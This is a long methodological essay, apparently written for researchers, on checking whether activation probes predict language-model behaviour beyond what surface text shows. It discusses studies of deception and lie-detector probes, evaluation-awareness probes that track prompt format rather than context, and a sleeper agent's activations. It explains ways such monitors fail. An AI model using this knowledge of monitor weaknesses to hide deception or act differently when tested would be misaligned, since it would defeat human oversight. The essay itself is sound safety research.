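The probes clearly beat the text classifiers on XSTest, but on OR-Bench the margin fell to 0.03 for one of the four models. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, so they seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Testing on XSTest alone would have understated this. The labels mark whether a request is unsafe, so the comparison doesn't test whether a reading predicts what a model does.

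Word counts can be nearly useless when the outcome depends on how a model's reasoning develops. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to identify the sentence where a model commits to deception. TF-IDF classifiers performed near chance, whether they used the latest sentence or all the reasoning so far, while activations carried a useful signal.

Text embeddings are a harder baseline to beat, but activations can outperform them just by encoding the text better. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) used a small model's activations on a prompt to predict how long other models' outputs would be. The activations predicted length better than text encoders did for every model and dataset tested, even though they can't contain the other models' internal states. Researchers can therefore use a different model's activations as a baseline. If those activations predict the outcome just as well as the original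 reading, the reading isn't evidence of anything specific to the model under study.

A probe can outperform a language model judge, even though the judge should be a strong baseline. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), a linear probe on a model's reasoning predicted whether its final response would be unsafe, with an F1 score of about 70. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are unsafe and the share of unsafe cases that are flagged.) Text classifiers scored about 50, and human annotators and GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe. The classifiers treated harmful reasoning as a sign of a harmful response, which it often wasn't. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the classifiers used the text rather than what information it contained.

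*Telling FIBS* describes the published comparisons between probes and text-only monitors as mixed. Probes did at least as well as the monitors on several tasks, but in another study, methods that use a model's internals failed to help an auditing agent. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also tested probes combined with language-model baselines, which is closer to nested prediction. Many of these pairings beat both of their components, but pairing the probe with a prompted Gemma-3-1B did much worse than the probe alone, so the way researchers combine the two scores matters.

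### Which steps of a model's reasoning matter

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) compared activations with most of these baselines. They tested how well each predicted whether a model could do without a particular step, roughly one sentence, in its reasoning about a mathematics problem.

To label the steps, they started with reasoning that led to a correct answer and deleted steps in two stages. The remaining text had to lead to the correct answer in at least four of five attempts and stay reasonably probable for the model. They labelled steps deleted in the first stage as removable and steps that survived both stages as important. They left steps deleted in the second stage unlabelled, so the test covers only the clearest cases.

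The probe was a small neural network applied to activations from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens. On balanced data, where guessing gives 50%, it was 80% to 84% accurate across five models and two benchmarks. Without the problem and the preceding steps as context, accuracy fell to between 57% and 76%. TF-IDF and text embeddings also did worse than the full probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge, reached at most about 60%, even when given all the reasoning.

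Nikankin and colleagues also tested these surface features:

- the step's relative position and its length in tokens
- the number of numerals and of arithmetic symbols
- its similarity in wording to earlier steps and to the problem
- whether it contained phrases typical of filler, verification, planning, computation or recalling facts.

Each feature had a low correlation with the probe's predictions. A linear regression on all of them did better than chance but much worse than the probe, so position and length are unlikely to explain most of the probe's accuracy. But the regression could have missed curved relationships, for example if steps in the middle mattered most. The researchers also compared the features with the probe, but did not add the probe's score to a model that already had the features.

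The data split is a greater concern. Nikankin and colleagues divided the labelled steps 80/20 into training and test sets, and they don't mention keeping steps from the same problem together. The share of removable steps varied widely between problems. If steps from one problem were in both sets, a probe could have identified the problem and used its share of removable steps to predict the test labels. This would have favoured activations with full context over the weaker baselines. The researchers also reported the best test accuracy across training epochs, which tends to inflate results.

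They conclude that the tokens don't show how important a step is, but their own cross-model experiment is evidence against this. They fed each model's reasoning to the other models and fitted probes to those models' activations. These probes predicted the labels about as well as probes on the original model's own activations. The other models' activations depend only on the text, so the text must contain information that the simpler baselines failed to extract.

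### What control tasks test

A flexible probe with enough parameters might memorise its training labels instead of detecting something the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a control task for parts of speech, researchers give every distinct word a random tag and use it wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always be a pronoun. The tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe can predict them only by learning which tag belongs to which word. Selectivity measures how much better the probe does on the real task:

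selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe has low selectivity when it scores not much higher on the real task than on a control task with random labels, which suggests that it could have memorised the real labels too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this inference, which assumes that activations contain nothing that would help with random labels. The paper's prompt-based method scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, but another test suggested that the method learned little by itself. Activations that identify each word make the control task easier, even for a probe that memorises little.

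High selectivity doesn't rule out confounding. Suppose a deception probe responds only to prompt length, and the deceptive examples are longer. It might be 80% accurate on the real labels but only 50% accurate on random ones. Its selectivity would be 30 points, even though length explains all of its success. The random labels are unrelated to both length and deception, so the control task can't show which of the two the probe detects.

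A control for a confounder has to preserve that confounder, either in the labels or by using a content-free direction. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) controlled this way for a token's position in a model's reasoning. They copied activations from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. A probe predicted from the activations whether the answer would be correct. But copying activations from earlier positions leads to correct answers more often, so the probe could have done well just by detecting position.

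To test whether position explained the probe's performance, one study shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's average AUROC was 0.836 on the real labels and 0.552 on the shuffled ones, so position explains little of its performance. However, the shuffle mixed labels from different questions, so the difference could partly reflect how easy each question was.

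### Shuffling readings within strata

A conditional permutation test applies the same idea to readings and outcomes. If the reading tells nothing more about the outcome once the covariates are known, exchanging readings between runs in the same stratum should make no systematic difference. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the within-stratum AUROC or the improvement in held-out log loss, and calculate it on the real data.
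2. Shuffle the readings among the runs in each stratum, leaving the outcomes and covariates in place.
3. Recalculate the statistic, repeating any model fitting that it involves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the k shuffles whose statistic is at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and k is the number that match or exceed the real value. If 12 of 999 shuffles do, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The added 1s count the real data as one of the 1,000 arrangements, which are all equally likely under conditional independence. The p-value therefore can't be 0, and its minimum with 999 shuffles is 0.001.

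Shuffling the readings across all runs would test whether they are associated with the behaviour at all, not whether they add anything to what the text shows. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts where length explained the whole association, 260 runs had both a high reading and the behaviour. Shuffling across all runs would give an average of 200 with a standard deviation of about 8, so the probe would appear to work. Shuffling separately within the long and short prompts would give an average of exactly 260, which matches the observed count.

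### Generating artificial readings

When covariates take too many values to form strata, researchers can generate new readings instead of shuffling the real ones. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method as the conditional randomisation test. It requires the distribution of the reading given the covariates. For example, readings on prompts of a given length might follow a normal distribution whose mean rises with length. The researcher draws an artificial reading for every run from this distribution, without using the outcome, and recalculates the statistic. After many repetitions, the researcher calculates the p-value with the same formula as for shuffling.

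The artificial readings have the same relationship to length as the real ones but no other connection to the outcome. If the real readings predict the outcome better than nearly all the artificial sets do, length can't explain the difference. The test makes almost no assumptions about how the outcome depends on length. This is the "model-X" approach, which *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes as making assumptions about the predictors and as few as possible about the outcome.

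The conditional randomization test suits probes because readings are often easier to collect than outcomes. A team could take readings on 100,000 prompts to estimate their distribution, then measure behaviour on only 1,000. The estimate still has to be accurate. If real readings rise sharply on very long prompts and the artificial readings drawn from the estimate don't, the real readings will predict violations better merely because they track length more closely. *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests* (2022) warns that poor artificial data can invalidate the test, but reports that even a simple normal approximation often controlled false discoveries in practice.

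### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proposed a test that needs only two predictions for each run. One regression predicts the reading from the covariates and another predicts the outcome, using any suitable method, such as splines or a random forest. Each run i then has the product

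Rᵢ = (reading − predicted reading) × (outcome − predicted outcome).

The test statistic for n runs is

T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If the reading and the outcome are conditionally independent and the regressions are accurate enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. For example, if 1,000 runs have products with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.25, T is √1,000 × 0.02 / 0.25, or about 2.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.011.

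The test resembles residualising, but its regressions can fit curved relationships. It mainly requires that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors in estimating the true averages shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. A very accurate regression for the reading can therefore compensate for a less accurate one for the outcome.

Shah and Peters show that testing whether the residuals are fully independent can give a false positive. If long prompts make both the readings and the outcomes more variable, the two sets of residuals will tend to be large on the same runs, so they are dependent even if the reading and the outcome are conditionally independent. Their average product is still zero, so the generalised covariance measure avoids this false positive. Like the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, however, it can miss associations that cancel between short and long prompts.

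### Why every test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters also proved that when a covariate is continuous, no test of conditional independence can be both valid and powerful without further assumptions. A test is valid at the 5% level if it gives false positives at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which conditional independence holds. Any such test also detects a real association at most 5% of the time, whatever the association and however large the sample, so it does no better than ignoring the data and reporting an association at random 5% of the time.

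Two runs almost never have exactly the same value of a continuous covariate, so runs can't be compared with the covariate held fixed. Any apparent association between readings and outcomes could arise because both change sharply, and together, between neighbouring values of the covariate. A test that allows for every such dependence can't detect a real association either.

The theorem doesn't apply when the covariates have only a few values, such as three formats, because researchers can test each stratum separately and combine the results. Text embeddings are effectively continuous, and token counts, though discrete, pose much the same practical problem if most counts occur only once.

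Every usable test makes some assumption about the data. Shuffling within length bins assumes that length makes no important difference inside a bin. The conditional randomisation test assumes that the researcher knows how readings depend on the covariates. The generalised covariance measure assumes that regression estimates of the average reading and average outcome, given the covariates, become accurate quickly enough as the sample grows. Researchers should say why the assumption is reasonable for their data. They can also run the test on simulated outcomes that depend only on the covariates. If a test at the 5% level finds an association in 20% of these simulations, its assumption doesn't hold closely enough.

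### Prompts from the same template

These tests also assume that runs are independent, but researchers often generate many prompts from a few templates. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, 50 from each, and that differences between templates account for half the variance in readings and a fifth of the variance in outcomes. The variance of the estimated association is then about 1 + 49 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5.9 times as large as with independent prompts. The sample therefore gives only about as much information as 170 independent prompts, and a test that ignores this will produce too many false positives.

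Splitting such prompts at random causes another problem, because the probe can detect templates that were in its training set. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that this kind of error inflated results in earlier versions. The author had built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, so the training set included rows built from the same items as the test rows.

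The remedy is to put all prompts from one template in the same part of the split. Tsatsos did this with XSTest by merging its 18 prompt types into eight groups, which kept each type of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts that share its alarming words. The probe was then always tested on a kind of prompt it had not seen in training.

Cross-fitting lets researchers use all the data without testing any model on examples it was trained on. They divide the templates into, say, five folds, fit the models on four, predict the outcomes in the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every fold. The probe, the text baseline and the regressions for the generalised covariance measure should all use the same split. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided their data by question and chose each probe's regularisation strength using only the training folds.

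If nested prediction uses a probe trained on the same outcome, the probe's readings will fit the outcomes unrealistically well on the runs it was trained on, and a second model fitted to those readings would rely on them too much. To avoid this, researchers can cross-fit the probe within the training folds as well, or fit it beforehand on separate data.

Permutation tests also have to account for which prompts share a template. If readings vary within templates, shuffling them inside each template controls for everything its prompts share. If readings differ mainly between templates, researchers can use a block shuffle, which moves each template's readings together. The number of templates then limits how small the p-value can be. With three high-reading and three low-reading templates, there are only 20 ways to assign the readings, so a one-sided p-value can't be below 0.05, even with thousands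 of prompts per template.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used a block shuffle to test whether probes transferred better between tasks that require the same type of reasoning. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. The 600 ordered pairs they compared came from only 25 tasks, so they shuffled the reasoning types among the tasks. None of the 100,000 shuffles produced a difference this large, which gives a p-value of 1/100,001.

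### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result does not show that the reading and the outcome are conditionally independent. On the 599 fresh logic questions, for example, the gain was 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.098. That interval is compatible both with activations adding nothing and with a gain nearly as large as the 0.106 found on the earlier questions.

To show that a reading adds little, researchers should decide in advance on the smallest gain that would matter, such as 0.02 in AUROC. If the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below 0.02, they can reasonably conclude that any gain is too small to be useful on prompts like those tested. If the interval extends above 0.02, they need more data. They should compute the interval by resampling whole templates or questions, because resampling individual runs would make it too narrow.

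Even a precise estimate that the reading adds almost nothing applies only to the chosen covariates, prompts and statistic. A reading that doesn't improve on a language-model judge's predictions may still be worth using if it takes much less compute. The activations behind a reading may also help cause the behaviour, even if the reading is redundant as a predictor.

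## Building prompts so that length, topic and format vary separately

Stratification, regression and conditional tests use whatever prompts the researcher already has. If nearly every long prompt is also multiple choice, the researcher has to estimate the separate effects of length and format from the few exceptions. A researcher who writes the prompts can remove this correlation with a crossed design, in which every combination of length, topic and format appears equally often.

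### A design with twelve kinds of prompt

Suppose the online shop's team writes 30 customer questions, 10 each about prices, delivery and returns. It writes every question in four versions, short or long and with or without lettered options. This gives 120 prompts, 10 for each of the 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of length, topic and format, which researchers call cells. The team takes a reading at the end of each prompt, samples 20 responses and records the share that name a competitor. Averaged over topics, the results might be:

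| Length | Format | Average reading | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Free text | 1 | 10% |
| Short | Lettered options | 4 | 10% |
| Long | Free text | 2 | 30% |
| Long | Lettered options | 5 | 30% |

Going from short to long prompts raises the probe reading by 1 and the violation rate by 20 points, so length is a confounder. Lettered options raise the reading by 3 without changing the violation rate. Format therefore doesn't confound the comparison here, but it would cause false alarms in a monitor with a fixed threshold.

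Among prompts from real customers, perhaps 90% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones have lettered options. Long prompts would then have an average reading of 4.7 and short ones 1.3, a difference of 3.4 instead of 1. A regression on length and format could recover the correct difference if it had the right form. But length and format have a correlation of 0.8, which multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, so the team would need about 2.8 times as many prompts for the same precision. If the correlation were perfect, as it is between reasoning type and source benchmark in the Qwen3-14B study, no regression could separate the two effects.

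Crossing doesn't stop length from affecting both the reading and the behaviour. Across the four rows of the table, the reading and the violation rate have a correlation of 0.32, all of it due to length. The team still has to compare prompts within cells, or add an indicator for each cell to a regression. If the 120 prompts were independent, a within-cell correlation would need to be about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. It has to be higher than that because four versions of one question are not independent.

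Crossed designs have also shown how much trivial features of a prompt can change behaviour. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They crossed five personas with five equivalent variants each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. For many items, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona. A probe that also responds to option symbols would then correlate with the answers simply because both vary with the symbols.

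Matched pairs are an alternative that takes less work. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* came from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task and similar style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presented the task as a test and the other as a request from a user. Matching keeps length and topic from distinguishing the two groups, but researchers also have to vary the format to find out whether the probe still works in a different one.

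### The 2×2 evaluation-awareness study

Most evaluation-awareness probes are trained on benchmark questions and chat requests, which differ in both context and format, so either could explain the probes' success. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used prompts with every combination of context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual). The study fitted two logistic-regression probes to last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

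The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user requests. Before matching, the requests had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for the questions. Devbunova matched the two length distributions in 30 bins, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The second probe was trained on all four cells, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

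| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | User requests from ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT requests in a benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 created the last cell by rewriting suitable requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The standard probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. When DeepSeek-V3 instead gave the requests a formal academic tone but left them as free text, the probe classified about 0% as evaluation. The standard probe's readings therefore depend much more on layout than on formality. Results were similar at the other layers.

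Whether the 94.5% are errors depends on what "deployment" means. Devbunova labelled the prompts by their origin, but once a request has become a question with four lettered options, little in the text may show that a user sent it. A human reader might also call it a test question. The result is good evidence that the standard probe can't separate context from format, but weaker evidence that its readings don't match what the prompt looks like.

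Devbunova's conclusion that the four-cell probe learned the underlying concept is much stronger than the evidence supports, because every source still has only one label. A probe could reach these scores by learning to separate MuTual lines and original benchmark questions from ShareGPT requests and DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. An opening line of dialogue gives a model little reason to think it is being tested, so the perfect score on MuTual suggests that the probe recognises the source.

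The study matched length only for the standard probe's two cells. MuTual lines are shorter than the casual requests, and the benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewrites. Evaluation prompts therefore tend to be shorter in both formats, which could help a probe identify them.

The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% is also a comparison between two different tests. The standard probe was trained without any rewritten requests, whereas the four-cell probe was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the remaining 20%, which came from the same sources. A fairer test would use new sources, such as another dialogue benchmark and another collection of user requests. DeepSeek-V3 could also rewrite the benchmark questions, so that its writing style no longer indicated deployment.

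Another useful check would be to train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and casual requests on one side and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. If context and format each shifted the activations by a fixed amount, no linear probe could learn this grouping. If a probe learned it about as well as the real grouping, the four-cell probe's success would show only that the four sources are easy to tell apart.

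### Why probes favour the larger feature

When two features both match the training labels, a linear probe relies more on the one that moves the activations further. Suppose benchmark format shifts one coordinate by +5 and casual format shifts it by −5, while an evaluation context shifts another coordinate by +1 and a deployment context shifts it by −1. In the standard training data, format and context always agree. Logistic regression with a very small penalty on large weights approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give the two classes readings of +1 and −1. These are 5/26 for format and 1/26 for context, so format contributes 96% of each training reading. A deployment prompt in benchmark format then gets a reading of 25/26 − 1/26 ≈ 0.92, and the probe classifies it as evaluation.

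Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, describe this preference mathematically. If v is the probe's weight on each principal direction of the data after rescaling to a variance of 1, the penalty on the original weights is

Σ vₖ² / λₖ,

where λₖ is the original variance along direction k. Relying on a high-variance direction therefore costs less. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and none correlates with another, which removes the discount. Standardising each coordinate, as Devbunova did, doesn't achieve this, because the coordinates remain correlated.

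Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on artificial data with an intended feature and a spurious one that was five times as large. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and half of test examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect test accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples, and still helped considerably when there were more. When such data has many noise coordinates, their theorem implies weights of about 0.97 on the intended feature and 0.02 on the spurious one, once both are on the same scale.

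Whitening doesn't require labels for the spurious feature, but the researcher has to supply some prompts where that feature and the label disagree. As their agreement approaches 100%, the theorem's formulas give the spurious and intended features the same weight, about 0.50. Whitening therefore could not identify context as the intended feature in Devbunova's standard training data, where format and context agree in every example.

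### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

A crossed design can also vary the wording that researchers use to build a probe. Noël paired each of six notices presenting a task as an evaluation with each of six presenting it as deployment, which gave 36 pairs, and kept the task text identical. For each pair, the probe direction was the difference between the average activations under the two notices. Noël scored each direction on the 400 separate items labelled "testing" or "deployment", using the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

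Three of the pairs use the same evaluation notice, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching a trial. Their deployment notices describe different situations, and they give different correlations between the score and the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models:

| Deployment notice | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | +0.94 |
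| A production service answering an app | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that larger models are more aware of evaluations if they used the first notice, and less aware if they used the third. Two published studies had disagreed in this way, and both of their correlations lie within the range of the 36 pairs.

A correlation based on four models could easily be noise. Noël therefore split the scoring items in half and estimated each pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, which implies a reliability of 0.87 for the full set of items. So the trend under a given pair of notices is largely repeatable for these four models.

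The directions also depended on the notices. Two directions from the same pair, built on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means parallel. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Suppose model A scores 0.25 under one pair and 0.15 under another, while model B scores 0.15 and 0.25. Each model and each pair averages 0.20, so neither explains any variance by itself, and all of it comes from the interaction between them. The real scores were close to this pattern. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 0.8% of the variance, and the ranking of the models was barely consistent across the 36 pairs.

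The reliability of a comparison between models, meaning the share of the variance in their scores that reflects stable differences between them, is

V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(rest)/(kn)),

for k framings and n blocks of test items. With one framing and one block, it was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, which means that the interaction between model and framing was about 47 times as large as the variance between models. Adding unlimited framings, with the number of item blocks in the study, would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would take about nine framings if models differ as much as published scores suggest.

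Unstated choices in the analysis also mattered. Noël computed the score in 12 ways that all fit one published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and which tokens to average over. When the choice of method was added as a factor, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

The exact percentages apply to four models and to notices that one researcher wrote. In two other model families, variance between models was also a small share of the total, but reliability across the three families ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. The study compares models, so its 0.8% figure does not directly measure whether readings distinguish prompts within one model.

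### How well a meaningless direction scores

Noël also measured the score of a direction with no information about evaluation. To build one from the 204 pairs of prompts used for a published probe, Noël multiplied each pair's difference in activations by +1 or −1 at random before averaging. The random signs remove the distinction between the two classes but leave the rest of the method unchanged, much as random labels do in a control task.

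These content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt layout. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190. The content-free average was 0.220 under one layout and 0.203 under the other. No model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the content-free average under both layouts.

Part of the reason is that the activations on testing and deployment items, like those of the sleeper agent, differ along many directions. An arbitrary direction had an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer. Choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers, and treating an AUROC of 0.3 as equivalent to one of 0.7, raises the score further. Researchers who report the best layer's AUROC should therefore compare it with the best-layer AUROCs of content-free directions instead of with 0.5.

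A probe that fails this comparison can still contain information about evaluation, but its score on these items is poor evidence of this. One of the two published studies was more robust. Its correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after Noël corrected for choosing the best layer, though Noël couldn't run the content-free check on it.

### Treating prompts as a random sample

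Researchers usually want conclusions about a kind of prompt, not just the particular wordings they wrote. If they treat those wordings as the only ones of interest, they commit what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. Their results then look more certain than they are, because another researcher would have chosen other wordings.

Suppose a probe's score varies between framings with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each test item adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4.

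| Design | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 framing, 400 items | 0.054 |
| 1 framing, 4,000 items | 0.050 |
| 10 framings, 40 items each | 0.025 |

Ten times as many items barely help, while spreading the original 400 over ten framings cuts the error by more than half.

The same applies to predicting behaviour. Suppose a team estimates the slope of violations on readings separately for five templates, and gets 0.3, 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.1 based on the spread between templates. With only five templates, the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.48. Because this interval includes zero, the team couldn't conclude that the probe works on new templates, even if each template had thousands of runs. When templates have unequal numbers of runs, a mixed-effects model with a random slope for each template also accounts for the variation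 between templates.

Only some changes to a prompt belong in the random sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to measure the same thing, which includes keeping the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant. The shop's team therefore treats length and format as fixed factors whose effects it wants to know, and the 30 questions as a sample of the many that customers could ask. If the team also paraphrases each question, the paraphrases are a second random factor.

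The responses to each prompt are also a random sample. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking one response per prompt can make ordinary sampling variation look like an effect of the prompt. If a prompt's true violation rate is 20%, a single response gives an estimate of 0% or 100%. With 20 responses, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

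When the same text appears under several framings, the analysis also needs to account for that reuse. Noël's 36 pairs contain only 12 different notices, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent gave a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, compared with 0.257 when the analysis accounted for the shared notices.

### Lie detectors that face conflicting cues

Researchers can also build prompts where the concept a probe should detect conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception this way. They asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 responses, half of them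 false. They counted a false response as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant, even though the model was playing a role.

In these data, the system prompt alone is enough to tell whether a response is true. The researchers therefore created a second version in which both responses come after the character's prompt, as if the model had written both in that role. A probe can no longer succeed by detecting the prompt. The true response is also now the less likely one, and it goes against the instruction to play the character.

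Three further datasets set truth against one cue at a time:

- Likelihood: a game awards points for false answers, and after many such answers the model gives another false one a higher probability.
- Persona belief: the system prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
- Instruction compliance: the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets.

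The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, counting true answers as the positive cases.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false responses to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
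| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance when both responses followed the character's prompt, but scored 0.819 and 0.991 when both followed the assistant's prompt. In each setup, one response followed a prompt that didn't produce it, so that mismatch alone doesn't explain the below-chance scores.

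On the compliance test, every earlier probe had an AUROC below 0.4 except one, whose readings were reversed on several other tests. But a probe that responds to truth can still score near 0, because the test includes only true answers that break the instruction and false answers that follow it. Suppose a probe's reading gains 1 point for a true answer and loses 1 for a false one, and gains 2 points if the answer follows the instruction and loses 2 if it doesn't. The true answers then get −1 and the false ones get +1, so the AUROC is 0. If all the answers followed the instruction, the same probe would have an AUROC of 1. Including all four combinations of truth and compliance would show how strongly a probe responds to each property.

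The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They added questions with a system prompt that calls for the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is yes. They trained the probe on both the right and wrong answers, labelling each by whether it was true, not by whether it followed the instruction. A version without the new topic (chemical symbols) in its factual statements and questions did almost as well, so the improvement over the fourth row appears to come from the questions with wrong-answer instructions.

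These questions made up a third of the training data. If a true statement counts as complying with the request to state a fact, truth and compliance matched in the other two-thirds. A probe that relied on compliance would have got a third of the examples wrong, so the correlation between them doesn't have to be zero.

The perfect scores on the three cue tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove those cues. The results on the characters are more persuasive because no characters appeared in training. The probe was still less reliable with some fictional roles. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC for a Harry Potter wizard was 0.693 under the shared prompt, against an average of 0.900 across all characters.

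The three cues also may not explain why the earlier probes failed. The middle three probes in the table had similarly low scores for compliance, but two did well under the shared character prompt and one did badly. Obeying a rule about brackets may have little in common with staying in character.

Gemma 4 31B is a clearer counterexample. The probe based on "Did you lie?" scored 1.000 with separate prompts and at least 0.990 on all three cue tests, but 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain. One untested explanation is that the model answers the follow-up question in character, so a flat-earther who truthfully says the Earth is round counts as lying. The persona-belief test might miss this because it only describes a character's private belief.

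### Unintended changes from rewriting

Crossed designs often rely on a language model to rewrite prompts, and the model may change more than the researcher asked for. In Devbunova's first batch, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in answers while converting requests into benchmark questions. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before the answers were removed and 94% to 95% afterwards. The study would have underestimated the effect of format if the answers had stayed in.

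In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) met the same problem when studying reward models, which score responses during training. They asked GPT-4o to change only a response's sentiment, but it also corrected typos. So they rewrote the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compared the two rewrites, which both had the corrections.

Suppose a casual request has a probe reading of 0 and a benchmark-style rewrite has a reading of 3, with 2 points coming from the format and 1 from the rewriter's tidier prose. Rewriting that version as a casual request removes the format but keeps the tidier prose, so the reading falls to 1. The difference between the two rewrites is 2, which is the effect of format alone. Comparing the benchmark-style rewrite with the original would give 3, which includes the effect of the tidier prose.

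The method assumes that the unintended changes are similar in both directions, and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the intended change. Conversion to multiple choice may violate the first assumption, because the rewriter has to invent answer options in one direction and delete them in the other. Noël did not rewrite the task text, but the notices still differ in tone, vocabulary and length.

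### From tracking a concept to predicting behaviour

Most of these experiments show what a probe responds to, not whether it predicts what a model will do. Devbunova and Noël compared probe readings with prompt labels and did not measure behaviour. In the lie-detector study, the models wrote the original responses, but the system prompt determined whether those responses were true. Under the shared prompt, the researchers inserted the true response themselves. A probe that ranks this response correctly can identify a true statement in a hostile context, but the model did not generate the statement in that context.

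To test whether probe readings predict behaviour, researchers have to record what the model does on the crossed prompts, as the shop's team does, and compare readings within cells with mixed outcomes.

A crossed design gives every cell the same weight, so estimating how well the probe would work in deployment requires weighting each cell by its share of real violations. Suppose the probe catches 80% of violations in free text and 20% in prompts with lettered options. The crossed average is 50% when violations are equally common in both formats, but if 90% of the violations in real use occur in free text, the probe would catch 74% of them. This estimate holds only if the prompts the team wrote resemble those that customers send.

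## Readings taken before, during and after the behaviour

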